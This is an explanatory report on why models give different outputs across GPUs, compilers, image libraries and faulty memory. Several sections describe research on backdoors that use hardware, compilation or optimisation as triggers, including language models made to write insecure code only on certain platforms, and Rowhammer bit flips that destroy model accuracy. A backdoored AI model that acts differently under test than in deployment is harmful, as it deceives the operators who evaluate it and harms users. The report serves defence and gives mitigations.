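These figures combine the effects of all three factors, so they do not show how much came from the GPU type. In Cankaya's experience, the number format and the attention implementation change a model's internal values more than the GPU type does, and the GPU type changes them more than the batch size or the number of GPUs does.

Yuan and colleagues advise researchers to sample several answers at random and report the average with error bars, or to use fp32 if they run greedy decoding once. They also offer LayerCast, which stores weights in bf16 to save memory but calculates in fp32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a later alternative that uses kernels with a fixed order of addition, which give identical results for the model's linear layers (its main matrix multiplications) on three generations of NVIDIA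 GPU.

A study's conclusions may hold on a new accelerator even if the model's replies change. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested how prompts, token limits and similar settings affect a model's score. They ran one 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, then repeated the runs on an RTX PRO 6000 with the same software and requests. About 58% of the replies differed in their tokens, but accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point. They recalculated nine of their 19 main verdicts for this model using the new replies, and none changed. They did not rerun the other ten, so this encouraging result covers only part of one study.

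The 58% figure is also surprising because both GPUs have the same architecture and the server used batch-invariant kernels, so Cankaya's results would suggest identical replies. Xu and Chen do not give a cause. The tensor cores are probably not responsible, because in a separate study, described below, the RTX PRO 6000 matched another GPU of that architecture bit for bit on the matrix multiplications tested. The two GPUs differ in their number of cores, which may have led the software to choose different kernels or divide the work differently. An operator should test two GPUs from the same generation before assuming that they give identical replies.

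Pass-or-fail verdicts are more sensitive. In *Same Model, Different People*, numerical settings changed six verdicts on whether a model treats groups equally. For most of them, the change in the measured gap between groups was too small to distinguish from zero in other samples, which suggests that the gap was already close to the limit. Auditors can inform readers better by reporting the gap with its uncertainty than by reporting only a pass or fail. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Xu and Chen measured refusals, so a move to new chips is a reason to repeat safety tests, as is a change of engine.

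Changing the chip can also reduce a model's accuracy to about chance. Evo 2, a DNA language model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next base in a sequence. It stores some values in FP8, an 8-bit format whose specification covers how to store numbers but not how to add them. In *Accuracy is not compatibility*, Ding and Qin (2026) ran the 40-billion-parameter version with the same weights on two GPUs. It predicted 91.7% of bases correctly on an H100 but only 25.7% on a newer RTX 5070 Ti, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

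The newer GPU added numbers more accurately than the H100. The 1-billion-parameter version of the model also failed, and in its first FP8 layer the newer GPU rounded 99.996% of the results correctly, compared with about 30% on the H100. The H100 cuts off small digits, which made that layer's results about 1.4% too small. When Ding and Qin shrank the exact results by the same 1.4%, the 1-billion-parameter version worked again.

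In the 40-billion-parameter version, Ding and Qin imitated the H100's arithmetic in only the first of 42 FP8 layers. This restored the model's ability to identify harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.434 to 0.869, almost exactly the 0.868 it scored on the H100. The model may have adapted to the H100's errors during training, but Ding and Qin did not test this. An attacker might also deliberately make a model depend on such errors.

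Evo 2's developers say this version requires a GPU of the H100's generation, and they publish tests that detect the failure. The 7-billion-parameter version works on the newer GPUs, so a model's size does not show whether it can be moved safely. Ding and Qin suggest that publishers of FP8 models supply reference outputs and acceptable error ranges, together with the hardware and software that produced them. They also propose rerunning the model's own tests with the same FP8 values added up in fp32, which does not require a second GPU. If the tests fail, the model depends on the less accurate sums, but a pass does not rule out such a dependence. Nobody has yet tried this check on other models.

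## Backdoors that appear only on certain hardware or after compilation

An attacker who can alter a model's weights can exploit rounding differences to make the model answer correctly on the machine where an operator tests it and wrongly on the machine that serves customers. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, built image-recognition models that do this. The type of GPU triggers the backdoor, and the input looks normal. Most other backdoors respond to something in the input, such as an odd phrase or a sticker in a photograph.

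### One image, two answers

An image classifier gives every possible label a logit and picks the highest. Möller and colleagues write the logits as f_θ(x; h), with θ again for the weights, x for the input and h for the hardware. The predicted label is

F_θ(x; h) = argmax_i f_θ(x; h)_i

that is, the label i with the largest logit. Changing h shifts the logits slightly but rarely changes the label. The attacker chooses a target image x̂ and alters θ so that

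F_θ(x̂; h₁) ≠ F_θ(x̂; h₂)

while the answers to other images stay the same.

Suppose the kettle shop uses such a model to judge whether a returned kettle is damaged. For one photograph of a broken kettle, the altered model gives "damaged" a logit of 7.300001 on the office GPU and 7.299999 on the data centre GPU, while "undamaged" gets 7.300000 on both (the figures are invented). The model therefore labels the kettle "undamaged" in the data centre, and the shop accepts it. If someone reruns the model on the same photograph in the office to investigate the error, it correctly answers "damaged".

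The attacker can publish the altered model on a site such as Hugging Face, and if the shop downloads it, there is no need to break into the shop's machines. But the attacker has to know that the shop uses two types of GPU, and needs access to both types to see how they round numbers.

### Three image models on five GPU set-ups

Möller and colleagues altered three models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer (ViT). They used NVIDIA's H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000 GPUs, plus an A100 in a mode that divides the chip among several users. For each pair of set-ups, they made 100 attempts, each with a different random image.

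In fp32, the attack's average success rate for each GPU was 94 to 98% on ViT and 100% on EfficientNet. It was also 100% on ResNet, except between the ordinary A100 and the divided one, which produced bit-identical results and so left no difference to exploit. On the other two models, even these two A100s rounded differently enough for the attack to work. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original accuracy.

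Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 against accidental differences, but it offers little protection against this attack. A finer format makes rounding errors smaller, but the attacker can compensate by making the tie closer. On ViT, the attack succeeded in 56% of attempts with a near tie alone, and in 96% when the weights were adjusted further so that the two GPUs rounded to opposite sides of the tie.

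The attack is narrow because each alteration affects only one chosen image. When one model was altered for up to four images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time, but it stopped working with more images. An attacker can make the model give a wrong answer on one type of GPU and the correct answer on the others. This worked in at least 90% of attempts for most combinations of model and GPU, but in only 64 to 69% for ViT on three of the GPUs.

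The researchers looked for where the two computations diverged by copying a model's internal values from one GPU to another partway through. In ViT, the first layer usually contributed most of the difference, while in the other two models small differences built up across many layers. Making only the first layer round identically would not stop the attack. On some pairs of GPUs, ViT's first layer already gave identical results, and the attack worked just as well because later layers still differed.

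### Models that change when compiled

A compiler, like the GPU, can make a backdoor appear in a model. In *ImpNet* (2022), a malicious compiler inserts the backdoor while translating the model, so inspecting the original weights reveals nothing. The backdoor worked every time in the tests and did not reduce accuracy. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line routine. The researchers considered it generally infeasible to find such code without knowing the precise attack.

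Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that the attacker can leave the compiler alone and alter only the weights. Compilers merge operations to save time. For example, one may replace

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in algebra but can round differently. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of agreement between a model and its compiled version:

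- semantic equivalence, where every input gets the same scores;
- decision equivalence, where every input gets the same label;
- observable decision equivalence, where every input that somebody tested gets the same label.

They checked PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime on 100 sampled images per model. Compilation always changed the scores slightly but never the labels. Such tests can establish only that the model's decisions match on the inputs tested (observable decision equivalence), so an attacker could still use an untested input to trigger a backdoor.

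In their attack, the trigger is a small patch in the corner of a picture. Before compilation, the patch had almost no effect on six image models, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about as normal as clean ones. After compilation, 96.6 to 100% of pictures with the patch got the attacker's label, while at least 99.9% of pictures without it kept the label they had before. The attack also succeeded 99% of the time on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. It is more flexible than the GPU attack because the patch works on any picture, but the attacker has to add the patch to the picture. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 3 percentage points compared with a clean model, which someone with the original could notice.

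Chen and colleagues then searched 100 unaltered models from among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. In 31 they found patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation at least 80% of the time, even with random values in the rest of the image. Because the patterns are fairly large and come from a deliberate search for near ties between the top two labels, they are better evidence of fragility than of ready-made backdoors.

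Compiled models can also produce wrong outputs without an attacker or a near tie. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines compiler bugs that do this without a crash or warning, so it makes sense to test the compiled version even when no one suspects a backdoor.

### Extensions to language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, applied the idea to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They assume that an operator checks a model in PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one at a time, and then switches on optimisations to serve it. The altered model misbehaves only when it runs with optimisation on and the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

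Under PyTorch's compiler, prompts with the phrase got the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time on average. The rate was 61.7% with CUDA graphs and 95.4% with 8-bit weights, which change the arithmetic most. The average fell to 55.3% when the researchers moved models prepared for PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, where some models kept the backdoor and others almost lost it.

These rates call for some caution because every task had only two possible answers. On the medical questions, even before they were altered, three of the seven models gave the attacker's answer to at least 97% of prompts with the phrase. The contrast between modes is better evidence. In the main comparison, the altered models gave the harmless answer to 89.5% of prompts with the phrase in eager mode and the attacker's answer to 86.0% under the compiler.

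*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a trigger phrase. Its training method amplifies the rounding differences inside the model until they reliably indicate which platform it is running on, and later layers act on that signal. In one demonstration, Qwen3-4B began each reply with an invisible character that identified the platform. The character was correct 92 to 99% of the time across several sets of platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPU, and server CPUs from Amazon and Alibaba.

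In a more harmful demonstration, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code. It did so in 49.0% of programming tasks on an A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before the training. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2 percentage points, so the model would probably have passed a routine evaluation.

Loose and colleagues could also tell an H100 from an H200, which is surprising because Cankaya found that the two gave identical internal values when running another model. The difference may come from the software's choice of kernels. If so, the trigger depends partly on the software set-up, which an update could change.

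*Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the closest counterpart for models that read both images and text. The backdoor becomes active when the image contains a trigger and the operator discards most of the tokens that represent the image to save computing time. Discarding tokens changes the computation far more than rounding does, so the attacker has a much larger difference to exploit.

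### Defences

The table shows how often three of the attacks still worked after each defence. The figures for Loose and colleagues refer to the invisible character on an H100 and an H200, because they did not test defences against the insecure code.

| Defence | Möller and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Loose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 to 100% in most cases | 85.0% | 100% |
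| Random noise | Little change until the noise is fairly large | 47.1% (noise in the input) | 65% or below 12%, depending on strength (noise in the weights) |
| Different number format | 10 to 25% (lower precision) | 77.1% (higher precision) | Below 1% (fp32) |
| Different batch size | Near 0% to near 100%, depending on the set-up | Not tested | Not tested |
| Removing 10% of the weights | Not tested | Not tested | Below 1% |
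| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0 to 6% after one step | 0.6% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, was the most reliable defence in the two studies in the table that tried it. A single step on 256 clean images removed most of the GPU-triggered backdoors, probably because even a slight change to the weights breaks a very close tie. Chen and colleagues found it less thorough against the compiler attack, where it reduced the success rate from 100% to 18% and 24% on two models with ten labels. A clean model would give the attacker's label about 10% of the time. Loose and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that become active when a user fine-tunes the model, so fine-tuning a model from an untrusted source carries its own risk.

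Changing the number format gave mixed results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, higher precision left most of the harmful answers in place but made them appear in eager mode too, where an ordinary check could find them. Running in fp32 almost completely stopped the platform signal but was considerably slower. Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects a particular defence might be able to design around it.

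### How realistic the attacks are

The attacker needs to know a lot about the operator's systems, although a guess sometimes works. Chen and colleagues found that a backdoor prepared for one compiler could also appear under others, especially on CPUs. They also confined a backdoor to PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where it succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with roughly chance (about 11%) elsewhere. Large groups of users often share a platform because they use the same cloud region or type of device, so an attacker could target such a group without studying any one operator.

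Anyone who can alter a model can use simpler attacks than a hardware trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in AI agents that depends only on the date. Benchmarks missed it because they average over ordinary use. People who repackage published models in compressed formats have enough access to add such a backdoor. An attack through a malicious software package requires no training. The main advantage of a hardware trigger is that the model behaves well when someone investigates it on a different machine.

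None of these studies tested whether a driver or library update disables the trigger. Cankaya's comparison of CUDA versions suggests that an update should matter only if it changes which kernels run. The closest evidence from the attacks themselves comes from switching to lower precision, which changes far more of the rounding than most updates would. After that switch, 10 to 25% of the backdoors in image models still worked. However, Möller and colleagues counted any disagreement between the two GPUs as a success, so some of those backdoors may give the wrong answer on the test machine instead. An update may therefore break a backdoor, but the near tie stays in the weights, and a later update could make the GPUs disagree again.

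Testing the compiled model on the deployment hardware, with realistic batch sizes, removes the difference between test and deployment conditions that these attacks rely on, but whether it reveals a backdoor depends on the inputs. Running a security scanner on code written on the A100 would probably have exposed the model built by Loose and colleagues, because insecure code was about four times as common as before. A test could catch the attack on a single photograph only if it included that photograph, and the corner-patch attack only if some test pictures had the patch. An operator who logs the set-up used for each answer can rerun a suspicious input under the same conditions. A different answer on another machine doesn't by itself prove an attack, since near ties also occur by accident.

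All of these results come from laboratory experiments. None of the studies reports a backdoor of this kind in a model that an organisation was using, or shows one surviving months of routine updates. Möller and colleagues and Loose and colleagues both worked with a batch size of one, meaning one input at a time, so it is unclear how well either attack would work on a busy server where the batch size keeps changing.

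## Image decoding, resizing and the operating system

Before a vision model receives a photograph, software decodes the file into pixels, converts the colours, shrinks the picture to the size the model expects and rescales the values. Developers can choose among several libraries for each step, and the libraries produce slightly different numbers. These differences can be far larger than the rounding differences inside a model. For example, changing the resizing method can remove a thin line from the picture.

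### From file to numbers

A JPEG file stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. To decode the block, a library adds up the patterns at their stored strengths and rounds each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, explains that some libraries use a faster method for this sum that loses some image quality, and that small errors in the cosine function also shift pixel values.

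Developers often change decoders for speed. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026) timed twelve of them in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*. On a mixture of camera originals and social-media copies, the fastest three were about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow (also known as PIL), a common Python imaging library. The decoders also differed in which files they could handle. One rejected all 276 WhatsApp pictures that contained an empty marker, and only three returned ordinary red, green and blue values for a picture stored with four colour components.

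Some hardware decoders output images in the NV12 format, which separates brightness from colour. Each pixel has its own 8-bit brightness value, but four neighbouring pixels share two 8-bit colour values, for an average of 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. Converting NV12 back to red, green and blue rarely gives exactly the same values as direct decoding. A photograph's EXIF data may also include an instruction to rotate it for display. In *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), the image loader ignored that instruction. A loader that followed it could give the same model the same photograph turned on its side.

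Suppose a customer photographs a hairline crack in a kettle, and the software has to shrink one row of the image from eight pixels to two. Every pixel in the row has a brightness of 200 except for one black pixel at the crack. Bilinear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, with less weight for those further from the new pixel's centre. The basic version averages only the two nearest pixels in the row, however much the image shrinks. A second version widens the average in proportion to the shrinkage.

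| Original row | Basic bilinear | Widened bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| 200 200 200 0 200 200 200 200 | 200, 200 | 164, 179 |
| 200 200 0 200 200 200 200 200 | 100, 200 | 150, 193 |

With the basic version, the crack vanishes from the first row. If the crack is one pixel further left, it halves the brightness of a new pixel. This error is called aliasing, and averaging over more pixels is a form of antialiasing. When a picture shrinks by a factor of eight in each direction, the basic version uses only 4 of every 64 pixels. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) mentions an attack that exploits this by hiding a different picture in the pixels that are used.

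Libraries can differ even when they all avoid aliasing. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), Pillow, PyTorch and JAX average over a wider area when antialiasing is on, while scikit-image blurs the picture before resizing it.

The last step, normalisation, subtracts a mean m from each value and divides by a standard deviation s. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and m = s = 0.5, a brightness of 200 becomes 0.57 and 164 becomes 0.29. An operator who uses another model's m and s shifts every input in the same way, which is fairly easy to repair. If the correct value is z = az′ + b, where z′ is the value the model received, then a weight w in the first layer gives

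w(az′ + b) = (wa)z′ + wb

so new weights and a new constant can absorb the mistake. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) uses this argument to repair even inverted colours. No such adjustment can restore a crack that resizing has removed.

### Five phones in front of a screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how much these steps matter on phones. They mounted five phones in a dark room, facing a computer screen that showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. The phones photographed each picture from the same five angles. They then ran all the photographs through MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, with fixed weights.

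They called a picture unstable if at least one version of it got a correct label and another got a clearly wrong one. They then varied one part of the process at a time.

| What varied | Versions | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 5 phones | 59 to 64% | 14 to 17% |
| JPEG quality | 3 levels | 54.0 to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9 to 55.2% | 9.66% |
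| Conversion of raw images | 2 programs | 49.96% and 54.75% | 14.11% |
| Operating system and processor | 5 other phones, same files | Not reported | 0.64% |

Accuracy again does not reflect most of the changes in labels. In the JPEG test, accuracy changed by half a percentage point, but 7.6% of the pictures were labelled correctly under some conditions and incorrectly under others.

The fourth row concerns the image signal processor, which corrects colours and removes noise before anyone sees the photograph. The researchers could not get full access to it on any phone, so they used ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop as stand-ins. From the published figures, about 9.5% of pictures got the right label only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop. This shows that this processing can have a large effect, but two desktop programs may differ more, or less, than the processors in two phones.

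The percentages cannot be summed. The tests used different numbers of versions, and each extra version gives a picture another chance to count as unstable. Some instability also has causes other than software. A Samsung phone that nobody touched took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, and the model labelled one of them "bubble".

For the last row, the researchers gave the same image files to five other phones. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones produced identical labels and confidence scores. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones also matched each other, but not the other three. The researchers suspected the JPEG decoder in the phones' operating systems, so they computed a hash of each decoded image. The hashes differed between the same two groups. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which store pixels without loss, all five phones agreed on every label.

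This is good evidence that the decoder caused the differences, although the researchers did not identify which decoder version each phone used. It also means the phones' different processors had no visible effect in this test, unlike the accelerators on which Pazienza and Cankaya ran much larger models. An operating-system update that replaced the decoder could presumably change an app's answers without any change to the app or its weights, but Cidon and colleagues did not test an update.

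### When training and deployment software differ

Researchers who evaluate image generators can also get different scores from the same pictures. They usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones. Software resizes both sets and passes them through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a list of features. The distance is

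FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^(1/2))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the real pictures' features, and μ̂ and Σ̂ are those of the generated ones. Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal, and a lower score is better.

Parmar and colleagues calculated FID for faces generated by StyleGAN2. The score was 2.98 when they resized both the real and the generated faces with Pillow's bicubic function. It rose to 7.45 when they resized only the generated faces with the bilinear functions that PyTorch and TensorFlow programs then used for FID. Recent generators usually differed by less than 1 point on this dataset, so a change of library could easily reverse their ranking.

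Resizing the two sets of images with different functions did more harm than using a poor function. When both sets went through the same function, the scores ranged only from 2.68 to 2.99, and the crudest method gave the lowest. JPEG compression can also distort the score. For a generator trained on JPEG pictures of churches, compressing its output improved the score from 4.00 to 3.48, even though compression only removes information.

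Classifiers show a similar pattern. *SysNoise* tested models on ImageNet with decoders, resizing methods and colour conversions that differed from those used in training. The table shows the losses for three of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizing, average (worst) | Colour conversion | All mismatches together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 3.95 |
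| MCUNet, for microcontrollers | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 9.97 |
| Swin-Tiny, a transformer | 81.32% | 0.18 | 0.42 (1.76) | 1.21 | 4.93 |

The last column also includes changes inside the model, such as the use of 8-bit numbers. Larger models within a family usually lost less accuracy. The effect also depended on the task, and changing the decoder had almost no effect on object detection. As with FID, consistent resizing mattered more than high-quality resizing. A ResNet-50 trained on images resized with smooth bilinear interpolation scored 76.6% when tested with the same method, but 72.2% with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels. A ResNet-50 trained and tested with nearest-neighbour resizing scored 76.0%.

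### Newer phones and vision-language models

Those experiments used small classifiers and older phones, and more recent studies address only some of the same questions. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Changing the JPEG compression level was enough to reorder the models' ranking on questions about points marked on a picture, such as which of two points is closer to the camera, but it made no significant difference on a more conventional benchmark. A customer who sends pictures to a hosted model may not know what compression the client software applies.

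Many vision-language models also set the number of tiles or visual tokens according to a picture's dimensions, which makes them sensitive to those dimensions in a way that older classifiers with a fixed input size are not. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) examines pictures near the boundaries, where one extra pixel of height or width changes the number of tiles or tokens. A difference in how two resizing programs round a picture's height could therefore have a much larger effect than slightly different pixel values.

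Modern phones combine several exposures and enhance the result, which complicates comparison with older cameras. *Deepfakes* (2025) reports that raw images from iPhone 13 and 15 Pro models made most detectors of generated images much less accurate. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested such detectors on a million smartphone photographs from the web, but almost none came from phones released in 2021 or later, so even this large collection provides little evidence about the phones people buy now.

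*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models trained on hospital ultrasound images on images from a cheap handheld probe. When the images were squeezed to the required shape, every head looked too small and measurements were off by 49.45 mm on average. Adding blank borders instead, which preserved the proportions, cut the error to 16.59 mm with the same images and weights. That was several times the error on hospital images, so preprocessing was only part of the problem.

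### A new default in Hugging Face transformers

Many vision-language models rely on Hugging Face's transformers library, which includes an image processor for each model to resize and normalise pictures. The older "slow" processors used Pillow and NumPy on the CPU. The "fast" ones use torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and can run on a GPU.

In the vLLM forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor?*, a user running Google's Gemma 3 model quotes the warning about the change and asks whether the fast processor would speed up the model. According to the warning, the fast processor would become the default in transformers 4.52, even for models saved with a slow one, causing "minor differences in outputs". Someone who had installed vLLM to serve Gemma might not have known that transformers was preparing the images.

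The warning is a better source for the planned date of the change than for the actual date. A page of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gave only "a future release" as the date for the new default. Later, according to a copy of the library's *release notes*, version 5.4.0 replaced the slow and fast classes with a single design with interchangeable backends. The current rule, described in Hugging Face's *Image Processor* documentation for version 5.10.1, is to use torchvision if it is installed and Pillow otherwise.

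Installing torchvision for an unrelated purpose can therefore change a model's inputs, even if the versions of transformers and the weights stay the same. A complete lockfile would show the new package, but not its effect. An operator can check which backend is active, or choose one explicitly:

```
processor.backend                                       shows the current choice
from_pretrained("model-name", use_fast=False)           keeps the slow processor (version 4)
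from_pretrained("model-name", backend="pil")            keeps the Pillow version (version 5)
```

The documentation recommends the Pillow version for "exact numerical parity with the original implementation", but offers it only for older models.

Hugging Face gives no figure for the "minor differences". If torchvision's antialiasing is on, they are probably much smaller than the gap Parmar and colleagues measured between PyTorch and Pillow, because both libraries then average over a wider area of the original when shrinking an image. An operator would still need to test the switch, because even if a typical photograph barely changes, a small difference could change the model's answer when it depends on a faint crack or a small printed number.

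### Remedies

Publishers can ship the preprocessing with the model. Hugging Face does part of this by storing a processor's settings in a file beside the weights. The file can specify the size, mean and standard deviation, but the installed library still does the resizing, and often another program has already decoded the picture. On a phone, the image signal processor has also changed the photograph before the app receives it. Cidon and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking raw images and converting them all with one program, but instability fell by only 11.5% on average, and just two of the five phones could take raw images.

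Fixed reference inputs can reveal the differences with little effort, though they don't remove them. A publisher could supply a few image files with the exact numbers the model should receive, much as Ding and Qin propose reference outputs for FP8 models. The operator would run the files through each new phone, operating system or library version and compare the results with the publisher's numbers. Comparing within a tolerance is more practical than using a hash, as Cidon and colleagues did, because a hash would also flag harmless changes. The files should include thin lines, odd dimensions, a rotated photograph and unusual JPEG types, because a faulty pipeline could leave an ordinary photograph almost unchanged. For image generators, Parmar and colleagues published clean-fid, a library with one fixed resizing method and precomputed statistics for common datasets, so researchers don't have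 to match these details themselves.

Training on varied preprocessing makes a model less sensitive to changes in decoding and resizing. *SysNoise* chose a decoder or resizing method at random during training. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow lost 1.1 points of accuracy when the decoder changed to FFmpeg, while one trained on a mixture of decoders lost 0.1. With mixed training, accuracy stayed between 75.8 and 76.4% across six resizing methods. The tests covered only methods used in training, so the model's behaviour with a new library is less certain. General robustness methods worked less well, and adversarial training, which uses deliberately difficult images, often made the drop in accuracy larger.

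Cidon and colleagues instead fine-tuned their classifier on pairs of photographs, penalising it when the two versions of a picture produced different internal values or predictions. With matching Samsung and iPhone photographs, instability between those phones fell to 3.91%. Using ten iPhone photographs per class gave 4.22%, and artificial changes in colour, brightness and compression gave 4.52% without any iPhone photographs. The paper reports a reduction of about 75%, but ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs had already reduced instability to about 7%, so the pairing accounts for less than half of that improvement.

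Only someone who can retrain the model can use this last remedy. The kettle shop, which downloads its model, can instead pin the backend, keep a folder of reference photographs and run them through the model again after every update.

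## Memory faults, drivers and firmware in GPUs

A matching hash shows that the file holding a model's weights is intact, but a GPU works from a copy of the weights in its own memory. That copy can change while the model runs if another user of the GPU attacks it or the hardware is defective. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, changed a single bit of such a copy and reduced the accuracy of image classifiers to that of random guessing.

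### How one bit can ruin a model

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading a row rapidly and repeatedly makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows. If enough leaks before the chip next refreshes those cells, a bit flips. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card with its own memory.

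The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. A defence in its memory tracks up to 16 heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Lin and colleagues hammered 17 or more rows at once, so the defence lost track of some. With 24 rows, each row received about 16,000 activations between refreshes, and the weakest bits flipped after about 12,300. The researchers found eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they hammered.

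The damage depends on which bit of a number flips. An fp16 number with sign bit s, exponent e and mantissa m normally has the value

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Take a weight of 0.03125, which is 2^−5, so e is 10, or 01010 in binary:

```
0 01010 0000000000   0.03125   the original weight
0 11010 0000000000   2048      first exponent bit flipped
0 01010 0001000000   0.0332    one mantissa bit flipped
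```

Most weights in a trained model lie between −1 and 1, so their first exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, and the result dominates every sum that includes it. In bf16, which has more exponent bits, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^128.

Lin and colleagues tested four of their eight bit flips on five ImageNet classifiers stored in fp16. Two changed the first exponent bit and two changed a bit in the mantissa. The table shows one of each kind.

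| Model | Original accuracy | Exponent bit flipped | Mantissa bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so guessing would score 0.1%. The table shows the worst result from 50 attempts per model, each of which hit a different weight. An attacker would need fewer attempts, because with the exponent bit in the table, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight. None of the bits landed on the first exponent bit of an fp32 weight, though the researchers expected to find one if they searched more of the memory.

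The attacker needs to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction off. Suppose the kettle shop rents time on an A6000 that it shares with a stranger. The stranger hammers his own memory to find a weak bit, then releases the memory containing it. The shop's program receives that memory and loads its weights there, and the stranger hammers the neighbouring rows. The attack worked because the victim used RAPIDS, a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. It would not work if the cloud company gave each customer a whole GPU or a separate part of a GPU's memory.

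### Error-correcting memory and the attacks of 2026

Error-correcting (ECC) memory stores extra check bits beside the data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. If two bits flip, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. If three flip, the error can look like a single flip elsewhere, and the hardware then changes a bit that was correct.

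ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, which flipped one bit per row. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to enable it. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or 3 GB, and in Lin and colleagues' tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. ECC is usually off in systems with this type of card.

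On a rented machine, the cloud company may decide whether ECC is on. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The same research group later rented an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 from a provider that gave customers no way to turn it on. The A100 and H100 use a different kind of memory, HBM, which has error correction built into the chips and active by default.

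GPUBreach attacked page tables instead of weights. A page table lists which parts of physical memory a program may use, and NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data. The researchers flipped a bit in one of their own entries so that it pointed to another page table, which they could then rewrite to reach all of the GPU's memory. They changed one branch instruction in the loaded code of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, and the accuracy of models that had scored up to 80% fell to 0%. The weights in memory were unchanged, and the model and library files would still have matched their hashes. The researchers call this stealthier than altering weights. The tampering is harder to detect, but a drop to 0% accuracy is easy to notice. An attacker with the same access could presumably make a subtler change.

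Rowhammer can also affect safety behaviour. *GPUBreach* cites earlier work that used bit flips on a GPU to jailbreak language models.

Two other groups attacked page tables in 2026. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account of one attack, GeForge, which caused 1,171 bit flips on a consumer RTX 3060 and gave the attacker full control of the computer. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GeForge works only if the owner has switched off the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The second attack, GPUBreach, took control even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusted.

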